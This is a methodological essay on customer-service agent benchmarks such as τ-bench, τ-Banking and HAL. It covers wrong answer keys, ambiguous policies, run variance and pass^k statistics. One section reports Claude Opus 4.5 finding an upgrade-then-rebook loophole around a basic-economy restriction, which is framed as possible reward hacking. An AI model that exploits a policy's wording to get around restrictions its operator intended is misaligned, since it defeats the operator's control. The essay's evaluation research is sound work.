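The false-pass rate was 80% of apparent successes in CXBench, 27% to 78% in the study of corrupt success, and 7% to 16% in Near-Miss. The three used different models and tasks, and they also differ in the range of steps that can cause a run to fail. Near-Miss checks only whether the agent had the facts before it acted, while the other two also check what it told the customer.

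Both of those fail a run for a single violation, so their pass rates fall as the number of requirements grows. If an agent meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of 10 requirements in 60% of runs and all of 20 in 36%, even though it is equally careful in both cases. A joint pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many requirements it covers.

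Failing the whole run is clearly right when the agent skips certain steps. If a bank's agent never tells a customer about the written confirmation, the customer may never send it, and good work elsewhere in the conversation doesn't make up for that. The same is true when an insurer's agent doesn't check who is calling.

Other steps are harder to defend as grounds for failure. CXBench requires agents on some insurance tasks to read the policy summary before checking the caller's authority. This order comes from an institution's workflow, and the cited regulations don't prescribe it. Agents broke this rule in 47 of the 466 false-passes, although many of those runs may have had other faults. Without the rule, Qwen3.6-plus would have had 24 joint passes instead of 18.

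Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores severity and suggest weighting violations by risk. But somebody would then have to decide how many small slips equal one missing notice, and an agent could offset a serious violation by being polite. It would be simpler to fail a run only when the agent violates a mandatory step and to report other violations as separate counts. CXBench's judge already marks each finding as critical, major or minor, so Yu and colleagues could publish a false-pass rate for critical failures without running new conversations.

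## Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

An agent can follow every rule and still fail because of a fault in the benchmark. The answer key may contradict the operator's policy, so the agent must break a rule to pass. Or the policy may leave a question open, so several actions are defensible but the key accepts only one.

In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) calls the contradiction an *annotation conflict* and the open question a *policy loophole*. Benchmark developers can fix an annotation conflict by correcting the key. For a policy loophole, they have to clarify the policy or accept more than one result, because changing the key would only replace one defensible answer with another.

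### Keys that contradict the policy

Under τ-bench's retail policy, customers may exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. In one task, Mei Davis wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version available, but the answer key exchanges item 8069050545 for itself. An agent that chose the correct replacement, item 3609437808, would fail because its final database would not match the answer key's.

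Cuadron and colleagues found this key when they checked every airline and retail task by hand. The keys for an e-reader and a pair of boots had the same fault. In one airline task, the customer's instructions named Liam Wilson, but the key booked a seat for Evelyn Wilson. They estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. τ²-Bench reused the tasks without correcting the errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% on its airline tasks, and they may have tied because the errors kept both from scoring higher.

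The audit also found that 31 of the 50 airline scripts and 53 of the 115 retail scripts lacked a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards the customer wanted to use. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, filled in the scripts and released the result as *τ-Bench Verified*. The table shows average pass rates over three runs, without their SABER safeguard.

| Model | Airline: original | Airline: Verified | Retail: original | Retail: Verified |
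|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 rose from last place to first. The original tasks had therefore lowered all the scores and misled readers about which model was best. But clearer scripts also make a task easier, so the increases don't measure the effect of wrong keys alone.

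Some of the listed corrections can't have changed any grade. For example, one removes an unnecessary calculation from a key, and another allows two cancellations to happen in either order. Neither correction affects what the grader checks, which is the final database and the text that the agent's messages must contain.

At least one correction is doubtful. The customer in this task claims that the airline already approved a cancellation by phone. The agent looks up the reservation but doesn't cancel it in the original key, while in the corrected key it does cancel. The airline's conditions for cancelling don't include a customer's report of a phone call, and in the banking tasks, acting on such an unverified claim is a mistake. The original key was right unless the reservation qualified for cancellation for some other reason.

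### Questions the policy leaves open

Cao, who also led the study of corrupt success, began with the policies themselves. Before looking at any runs, and with some help from AI tools, Cao applied four tests to each clause of the airline and retail policies:

- **Scope:** does the clause cover the situation?
- **Boundary:** does it deal with edge cases, such as a customer who declines an offer?
- **Composition:** is it clear how the clause combines with others?
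- **Assumption:** does it depend on something that the policy never states?

These tests revealed 15 gaps in the airline policy and 2 in the retail policy. Cao sorted the gaps into five kinds:

| Kind of gap | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | 4 | May the agent cancel and rebook a ticket that it may not change? |
| Silence on an edge case | 6 | If a change costs nothing, does the customer still have to name a payment method? |
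| Implicit precondition | 4 | When exactly does the 24-hour period for cancelling start and end? |
| Compositional ambiguity | 3 | After an upgrade, do the rules for the new cabin apply? |
| Conflicting clauses | 0 | The only candidate turned out to be a task with a wrong key. |

GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 had each attempted every task four times. Cao then read runs of the tasks that any of these agents had failed at least once. Cao counted a task as affected if an agent had relied on an ambiguous clause to make a decision that a competent employee could have defended. Seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks were affected.

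| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Average | 37% | 51% |

GPT-5, the strongest of the three models on the other tasks, lost the most. Without the seven tasks, its overall airline score would rise from 60.0% to 64.5%, while the other two would gain less than a point each. If the seven tasks were simply hard enough to bring every model down to about the same level, the strongest model would lose the most, which is close to the pattern in the table. Cao is therefore wrong to rule out difficulty on the grounds that a stronger model should lose less on harder tasks.

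The selection of tasks also exaggerates the difference. A task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, while the other 43 include any tasks that every model passed every time. Each model also made only 28 attempts at the affected tasks. GPT-5 passed 9 and Kimi passed 12, a difference of only three runs. These results show that an ambiguous policy can decide whether a run passes, but they are weak evidence that ambiguity generally hurts stronger models more.

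The same limits apply to Cao's finding that models were less consistent on the affected tasks. Cao measured this by the variance of a model's four results on a task, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs it passed. The variance is 0 if all four runs agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.110 on the affected tasks and 0.068 on the others. A task that every run passes has a variance of 0 and could only be in the second group.

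### Why the retail tasks escaped

The retail policy also has ambiguous clauses. It allows an agent to call the tools for changing an order only once per order, but doesn't specify whether a failed call counts. It also doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel or return an order after changing its items.

Neither gap affected a score, because the retail tools leave the agent no choice. Once an agent changes an order's items, the order is no longer "pending" and the tools reject further changes. Cao counted 32 checks of this kind in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools. Airline reservations mostly keep their status after a change, so an agent can upgrade a ticket and then change its flights, or cancel it and book another. Several airline rules also depend on combinations of cabin, insurance and membership that the tools don't check.

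Cao argues that ambiguity matters when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. This fits both domains, but the airline has both a more complicated policy and less restrictive tools, so the comparison can't separate their effects, as Cao acknowledges. A better test would add stricter checks to the airline tools and leave the policy unchanged.

Strict tools don't prevent every failure caused by an unclear rule. If an agent thought Mei Davis could make both a return and an exchange, and began with the exchange, the tools would then block the return. They would have enforced the intended rule, but only after the agent had made the wrong choice.

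### Upgrading a ticket in order to change it

The airline policy prohibits changes to basic economy flights. It also allows every passenger, including those in basic economy, to "change cabin without changing the flights". A customer could pay to move from basic economy to economy and then ask for different flights. The policy does not specify whether the original restriction would still apply.

Two answer keys conflict on whether an agent may upgrade a ticket in order to change the flights. In one task, a customer named Ivan Rossi wants to replace a basic economy trip from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami with a nonstop flight, and is willing to upgrade if necessary. In the original key, the agent upgraded the ticket in one call and changed the flights in a second. In another task, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a different date. The correct response under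 that key is to refuse both requests, so an agent that upgrades the ticket and then changes the date fails.

The models' answers also differed. GPT-5 and Mistral told Rossi that he had to upgrade before changing flights. Kimi said he could upgrade, but that the restriction would still apply afterwards. Only 1 of the 12 runs passed. In three of the failures, one per model, the agent made the upgrade and the flight change in a single call, which Cuadron and colleagues accept as correct in τ-Bench Verified.

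Claude Opus 4.5 used the upgrade route to help a distressed customer in τ²-Bench. In reasoning included in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model worked out the two steps from the policy and concluded that they would cost the customer more but were "a legitimate path within the policy". Anthropic also calls the solution legitimate and notes that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure". It adds that finding a way around a restriction could in other contexts count as *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the wording of a rule or goal in an unintended way.

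In the system card for the same model, however, Anthropic describes the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent", and advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy. Anthropic's corrected tasks also reversed the order of two other models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks (63% and 70%) but slightly above it on the corrected ones (77.9% and 77.4%).

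The upgrade is easier to defend if the customer keeps the more expensive ticket, because they have then paid for a fare that allows changes. According to the system card, the model sometimes considered downgrading the ticket back to basic economy after changing the flights. If the airline also refunded the price difference, the restriction on basic economy would have no effect.

The system card treats cancelling and rebooking as a second loophole. But in the run that introduces τ-bench, the agent offers Mia Li this option, and it counts as the correct response. The policy allowed the cancellation because her ticket was less than 24 hours old. An agent that cancels a ticket when the policy forbids it breaks a clear rule, whatever it books afterwards.

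### Compensation without a change

Another disputed clause covers travel certificates. If a customer complains about a delayed flight and wants to change or cancel the reservation, the agent may offer a certificate worth $50 per passenger "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation".

In one task, Noah Muller complains about a delay. He is a gold member and has travel insurance, so he meets every condition for a certificate except that he isn't changing or cancelling his flight. The original key gave him a $50 certificate anyway. In a similar task, the key gave Ethan Martin $150 for three passengers. Only one of 24 runs on these two tasks passed.

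In one of GPT-5's runs for Martin, the agent interpreted the guidelines as allowing compensation only after a change, so it changed his flights and then issued a certificate for exactly $150. It did everything in the key but failed because the key's database still contained the old flights.

Cuadron and colleagues consider both keys wrong, because the policy forbids a certificate without a change or cancellation. Cao considers the clause ambiguous, because "after" might describe the usual order of events rather than set a condition. Cao points out that the benchmark's original author and later maintainers chose opposite answers, which would be surprising if the clause were clear.

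Cuadron and colleagues have the better argument. The clause mentions changing or cancelling twice, first as something the customer wants and then as something the agent has done. Cao's more lenient reading makes both mentions unnecessary. Disagreement between authors can also come from carelessness, as with the item exchanged for itself.

This matters for Cao's main result because the lower average on the affected tasks comes almost entirely from two tasks whose keys were probably wrong. Without them, the models passed 30 of 60 runs on the five remaining affected tasks, or 50%, compared with 51% on the 43 unaffected tasks. At least six of Kimi's eight failures on the two excluded tasks also came from repeated tool errors unrelated to the policy. GPT-5 still did worse on the five remaining tasks than on the unaffected ones, passing 45% of its runs, while Kimi and Mistral did better.

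### Reading traces to find faulty tasks

A person who reads only the policy and the answer key can miss faults that become obvious in a run. Kirgis and colleagues (May 2026) therefore looked for faulty airline tasks in the traces of 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

They started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that stronger models failed relatively often. They used these to write instructions for two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges received the policy, the trace and the answer key, and went through five steps:

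1. Confirm that the run failed.
2. Check whether the agent clearly broke the policy. If so, the failure is genuine.
3. Check whether it ignored something the customer clearly wanted. If so, the failure is again genuine.
4. Look for a fault in the benchmark, such as a key that conflicts with the policy or the tool results, or instructions that allow several interpretations.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent passed the checks in steps 2 and 3 and a fault from step 4 best explains the failure.

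Kirgis and colleagues then checked each task themselves and found faults in 25 of the 50: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. For example, a tool for upgrading the cabin changed only the price.

Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5, the chance of passing a task in all five runs, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Because the original figure is 48% lower, Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by nearly half.

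The size of this increase depends heavily on how they chose the tasks. Exactly half of the tasks remained, so the average pass^5 on the excluded half, $x$, follows from

$$\frac{40.0 + x}{2} = 20.8, \qquad x = 1.6$$

The agents had almost never passed an excluded task five times out of five. Removing any 25 tasks with such low scores would roughly double the average, even if they were all difficult but fair. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the 25 tasks are faulty.

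Two audits give good evidence that most of the flagged tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues finished their audit before learning of the one by Cuadron and colleagues. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance, and both flagged 20. The LLM judges were useful for finding candidates but flagged too many tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers considered faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25.

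However, the procedure can only correct scores upward. The judges considered only failed runs, so they couldn't find keys that let bad runs pass, such as those that reward an agent for doing nothing. An audit that also sampled successful runs would give a more balanced estimate.

### Repairing the tasks or the policy

τ³-bench changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. In Sierra's release announcement, Shi and colleagues credit many of the corrections to the audit by Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, and to contributions from users, including Anthropic. The revisions changed the customers' scripts and the keys, but Cao found that both policy files were identical to the old ones, down to the last byte.

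Noah Muller now explicitly refuses to change or cancel his flight, and the answer key no longer includes a certificate. The new key adopts the strict reading, since Muller could still receive compensation under the lenient one, although Cao describes the change as avoiding the ambiguity. The repair also adds to the number of tasks an agent can pass by doing nothing, because this one no longer requires a write call.

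Ivan Rossi now asks to upgrade first and change the flights afterwards, and the customer with the family emergency refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Both cases fit a single rule, that an agent may use the upgrade route if the customer wants it, although Cao calls them opposite answers to the same question. But the policy doesn't contain this rule, so an agent that interprets the restriction strictly will still refuse Rossi's request and fail. The author of a new task might also interpret it strictly.

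Cao proposes adding one sentence to the policy for each disputed point. The sentence on upgrades would bar the agent from suggesting one as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This would settle the question for all current and future tasks. It would also change the test for every agent, so scores from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

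The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) removed the faulty tasks instead, leaving 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the reduced set. The team's paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses these 26 tasks for its main results. The best of 13 agents scores 83.1% on the reduced set, compared with 58.8% on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for all 50 tasks. The average score is 62% on the reduced set and 44% on the full set.

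If both pages list the same agents, these averages imply that the agents passed about a quarter of their runs on the 24 excluded tasks. Some of those passes are probably as misleading as the failures, because a few of the keys required an agent to break the policy. Removing the tasks eliminates both kinds of error without anyone having to agree on the right answer. But each remaining task now accounts for almost 4 percentage points of the score, and fewer tasks require an agent to interpret a difficult rule.

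A benchmark can also keep a task and accept several outcomes. For some tasks, τ-Bench Verified lists more than one correct sequence of actions. If a customer gives no clear reason for cancelling an order, for example, the agent may record either "ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed". This works well when the operator has no reason to prefer one result, but a task that accepts both a flight change and a refusal can't show whether the agent applies a disputed restriction as the operator intended. For those tasks, the operator has to decide what the restriction means and write that into the policy.

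## Repeated runs and statistical uncertainty

Even with a correct answer key, one run is weak evidence, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose 1,000 customers a week ask for the same kind of refund, and the agent gets it right 90% of the time. A single test run will probably pass, but about 100 customers a week will still get the wrong result.

Repeated successes rule out low success rates only slowly. At the usual 95% confidence level, one pass in one run is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, and eight passes in eight runs are compatible with a rate as low as about 69%.

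*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, includes an extreme case of variation between runs. On one expense task with partial credit, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. A single run could therefore make either model look better.

### Why identical runs diverge

A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences on the servers can still change the choice.

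*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding task at temperature 0. Both began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole folder and succeeded.

One study ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. In customer-service tests, the simulated user adds another source of randomness.

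*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, treats variation between runs as less of a problem. Over three full runs, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and the ranking of models did not change. But Bjarnason and colleagues found similar variation, from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A spread of about one point matters little when models are ten points apart, but it can reverse the ranking of models that are one point apart.

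The LLM judge added almost as much noise as the agents did. When it graded the same traces three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points, and in one of the three gradings the two models practically tied.

### pass^k and pass@k

*pass^k* is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. *pass@k* is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. The pass@k metric comes from code generation, where a program can try several solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service, where an agent has only one chance to serve each customer.

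If an agent runs each of $M$ tasks $n$ times and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$, so the first fraction is the share of all groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. For $k=1$, both measures equal the average success rate.

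Suppose two agents each run two tasks eight times:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 75% | 51% | 99% |
| B | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 21% | 100% |

There are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight. Agent A succeeds on all four runs in every one of the 70 groups on the first task but in only one group on the second, so its pass^4 is $(1 + 1/70)/2$, or about 51%. Agent B succeeds on all four runs in 15 of the 70 groups on each task, so its pass^4 is about 21%.

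Raising the average success rate to the fourth power would give both agents 32% and hide this difference. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore advises calculating pass^k for each task first and then averaging. The paper also shows that estimating each task's pass^k as $(c_i/n)^k$ gives results that are too high on average, because the formula can count the same successful run more than once.

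All of agent A's failures are on one task, so an operator could send that kind of request to a human and let the agent handle the other kind. Agent B fails occasionally on both tasks, so the operator has no obvious kind of request to send to a human.

Pass^4 does not predict how many customers an agent will fail, because each customer needs only one success. If the two requests are equally common, both agents will fail a quarter of customers. If nine in ten customers make the first request, agent A will fail 5% of all customers and agent B will still fail 25%. The failure rate in deployment depends on the mix of requests, and benchmark designers choose tasks to be informative, not to match that mix.

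The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, agents attempt each of 80 spreadsheet and document tasks five times. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led on pass^5 with 62.5%, Inkling 2 Small on pass@1 with 71.3%, and Inkling 2 Mini on pass@5 with 91.3%. Since no model scored above 71.3% on pass@1, GPT-6.2 Astra's pass^5 score was at most 9 points below its pass@1 score. GPT-4o dropped further on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, from over 60% on a single run to under 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

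### From one run to four in τ-Banking

In the original τ-Banking tests, the best pass^1 was 25.5% and the best pass^4 was 13.4%. Both results are for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, but Shi and colleagues obtained them with different search setups, so the difference between them is not the drop from pass^1 to pass^4 for any one agent. The table compares pass^1 and pass^4 under the same search setup.

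| Model and access to documents | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, terminal | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Qwen3 embedding search | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, gold documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |

With four runs per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. GPT-5.2 passed all four runs on 13 of the 97 tasks with embedding search and on 9 with a terminal. A difference of four tasks is too small to show that embedding search makes the agent more consistent.

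If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5.2, a pass^1 of 25.5% would have meant a pass^4 of only about 0.4%. The actual figures were much higher, so its successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

### How much a small set of tasks can show

If an agent's success rate is $p$ and it attempts each of $M$ tasks once, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

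At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±14 points for the 50 original airline tasks, ±19 for the 26 that remain in Princeton's reduced set, and ±10 for the 97 banking tasks. It describes how far the score might have moved with a different sample of similar tasks. This assumes random sampling, but authors choose tasks deliberately, and adding more tasks chosen the same way can't correct a biased selection.

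Some leaderboards leave readers to work out the margin of error themselves. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's older *TAU-bench Airline* ranking, the top entry, o4-mini, scored 56% in a single run, which leaves a margin of about 42% to 70%. The ranking's "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across an agent's runs, so an entry with one run has no interval.

The top three scores on Artificial Analysis' banking ranking are between 50.5% and 51.3%. Each score is an average over five runs per task, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

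If all 97 tasks were equally hard, the 485 attempts would be as informative as 485 separate tasks, and the margin would be ±4.4 points. If the model always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the repeats would add no information, and the margin would still be ±10 points. The true margin lies between these, and the 0.8-point gap between first and third place is much smaller than either.

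### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty with a standard formula. With $M$ tasks and $n$ runs of each, the variance of the average score $\bar p$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of single runs within a task. Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding runs per task shrinks only the second.

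In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each model five times on each problem. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repeating those problems added little information. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

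These were single-answer coding problems run at a low temperature, and results may vary more by chance in conversations. When given a terminal, GPT-5.2 passed some runs and failed others on at least 21 of the 97 banking tasks, over only four runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the *intraclass correlation*, $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than from the agent's inconsistency. Calculating it requires at least two runs per task, and many benchmarks report only one.

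More runs help a lot if the question is which agent does better on exactly these tasks. Differences between tasks then no longer count as uncertainty, and enough runs can make the remaining error as small as you like. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, on their 500 tasks, an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point improvement requires about 9 runs per agent, and the same chance of detecting a one-point improvement requires 36. A smaller benchmark needs more runs, so the 97 banking tasks would need about 46 to detect a two-point improvement if their results varied as much from run to run.

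### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, some tasks will be hard for both. Comparing the agents task by task removes this shared difficulty, which the margins around their separate scores still include. For scores $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The more the agents' successes coincide, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty about their difference.

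Suppose two agents attempt the 97 banking tasks once each. The first passes 12 tasks that the second fails, the second passes 2 that the first fails, and they agree on the rest. The first agent therefore leads by about 10 points. If the two scores were unrelated and near 50%, the margin for their difference would be ±14 points, so the gap could be due to chance. A paired test uses only the 14 tasks on which the agents differ. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the first agent is probably better. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, so a 10 to 4 result, a gap of about 6 points, would not show which agent is better.

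Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on the 507 business workflows from *One Success Isn't Reliability*. In retail, its score rose from 64.0% to 67.9%. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give this 3.9-point gain a standard error of 5.9 points, but pairing them reduced the error to 0.8 points. In banking, the score rose by 14.5 points, and pairing reduced the standard error from 4.5 to 1.2 points.

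The paired errors may understate how uncertain the gains would be on new tasks. The model got worse on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, which suggests that the training's effect varied more between tasks than an error of 1.2 points implies. Both gains would still be statistically significant if the errors were twice as large.

However, pairing may not be enough to separate very close ranks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues used paired comparisons and still could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

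### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

The study behind Princeton's reduced airline set, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, first appeared in February 2026. It treats repeatability as one part of reliability. The current version covers 15 models on the 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks such as web research. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and measured four things:

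- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time.
- **Robustness:** how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's confidence, which it rates after finishing a task, matches its success. *Calibration* is high if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. *Discrimination* is high if it is more confident about its successes than about its failures.
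- **Safety:** how often an LLM judge finds a violation, such as an unauthorised change, and how severe it is.

For consistency of results, they use the share $\hat p_t$ of successful runs on each of $T$ tasks:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1 - 4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)\bigr]$$

A task contributes 1 to the consistency score if all its runs agree and 0 if they split evenly, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. With only five runs, the score also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

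The safety score multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity, which is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

An agent with medium violations in 10% of runs gets a safety score of 0.95, and so does an agent with serious violations in 5% of runs, though a bank might well prefer the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Averaging severity within the safety score has the same problem, to a lesser degree.

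Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke the rules less often. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Most models already handled tool failures and changed formats well, but sensitivity to rewording still varied widely. Results became only slightly more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

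Consistency and accuracy are only loosely connected in an older set of results for 13 agents on Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. The page's consistency figures match the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The most accurate agent, at 83.1%, got the same result in every run on 20 of the 26 tasks. An agent with 78.5% accuracy did so on only 13 tasks. The least accurate agent, at 32.1%, did so on 18, presumably because it failed many of them every time.

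Calibration improved partly because accuracy did. An agent that is always completely confident gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy, so its calibration improves whenever it solves more tasks, even though it is still just as confident when it fails. Several of the weaker agents on Princeton's page come close to this pattern. One with 50.0% accuracy has a calibration score of 0.52, and one with 44.6% has 0.46. Discrimination is a better test of whether an agent's confidence separates the tasks it solves from the ones it fails, and it improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA.

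The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which their developers have since replaced. On the spreadsheet tasks, a different benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell only slightly between one run and five, which suggests that consistency may now be improving. Repeating the airline runs with current models would test this more directly, but with 26 tasks, it could detect only a large change.

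## Comparing scores across models and test setups

Even when averaged over many runs, a score depends on the harness, the simulated user and the version of the tasks as well as the model. GPT-5's published scores on the airline tasks, for example, range from 30% to 79%.

### What can differ between two scores

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe how the team behind HAL tested nine models on nine benchmarks. In earlier published results, they found only two of these benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of the models with the same harness. Their paper documents many differences that a model's name can hide:

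- The model can change under the same name. Together AI, which hosts open models, switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version on the day that version came out.
- Reasoning settings with the same label aren't equivalent. In HAL's runs, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish what its settings mean.
- Developers add their own instructions. Anthropic extended the airline policy with a passage telling Claude Opus 4.1 to make better use of its reasoning, while OpenAI ran o4-mini without custom prompts or tools.
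- The harness can turn a technical fault into a wrong answer. If a provider rejects a request because of heavy traffic and the harness doesn't try again, the task counts as failed.
- The customer can differ. The developers of GLM-4.5 used an "optimized user simulator" for their airline scores.

Correcting the tasks can affect scores as much as any of these factors. In runs by Cuadron and colleagues, corrections raised GPT-5's airline score from 45% to 79%.

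### GPT-5 at 30% and at 60%

GPT-5 passed 30% of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in HAL's 2025 results and 60% of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks in Cao's 2026 audit.

The most obvious difference is the harness. HAL used its Generalist agent, a program the team also ran on coding and science benchmarks. The agent acts by writing Python code, makes a new plan every four steps and may take up to 200 steps. It also has web search, a browser and a command line, none of which an airline agent needs. Cao's runs presumably used the simpler tool-calling agent that comes with τ²-bench.

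HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* ranking gives a cleaner comparison because it lists most models twice, once with the Generalist agent and once with a tool-calling agent written for τ-bench. Each score comes from a single run of the 50 tasks.

| Model | Generalist | Tool-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 48% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 18% | 56% |
| o3 | 20% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18% | 44% |
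| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 44% |

GPT-5 scored 18 points higher with the tool-calling agent than with the other agent, and cost $24 instead of $53. Switching to the tool-calling agent also raised o4-mini's score by 38 points, but it lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore led o4-mini by 38 points with the other agent and trailed it by 12 with the tool-calling agent.

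Part of the Generalist's deficit came from the error Liu found, in which HAL counted ungraded runs as failures. The error may have affected GPT-5 to a different degree than the other models.

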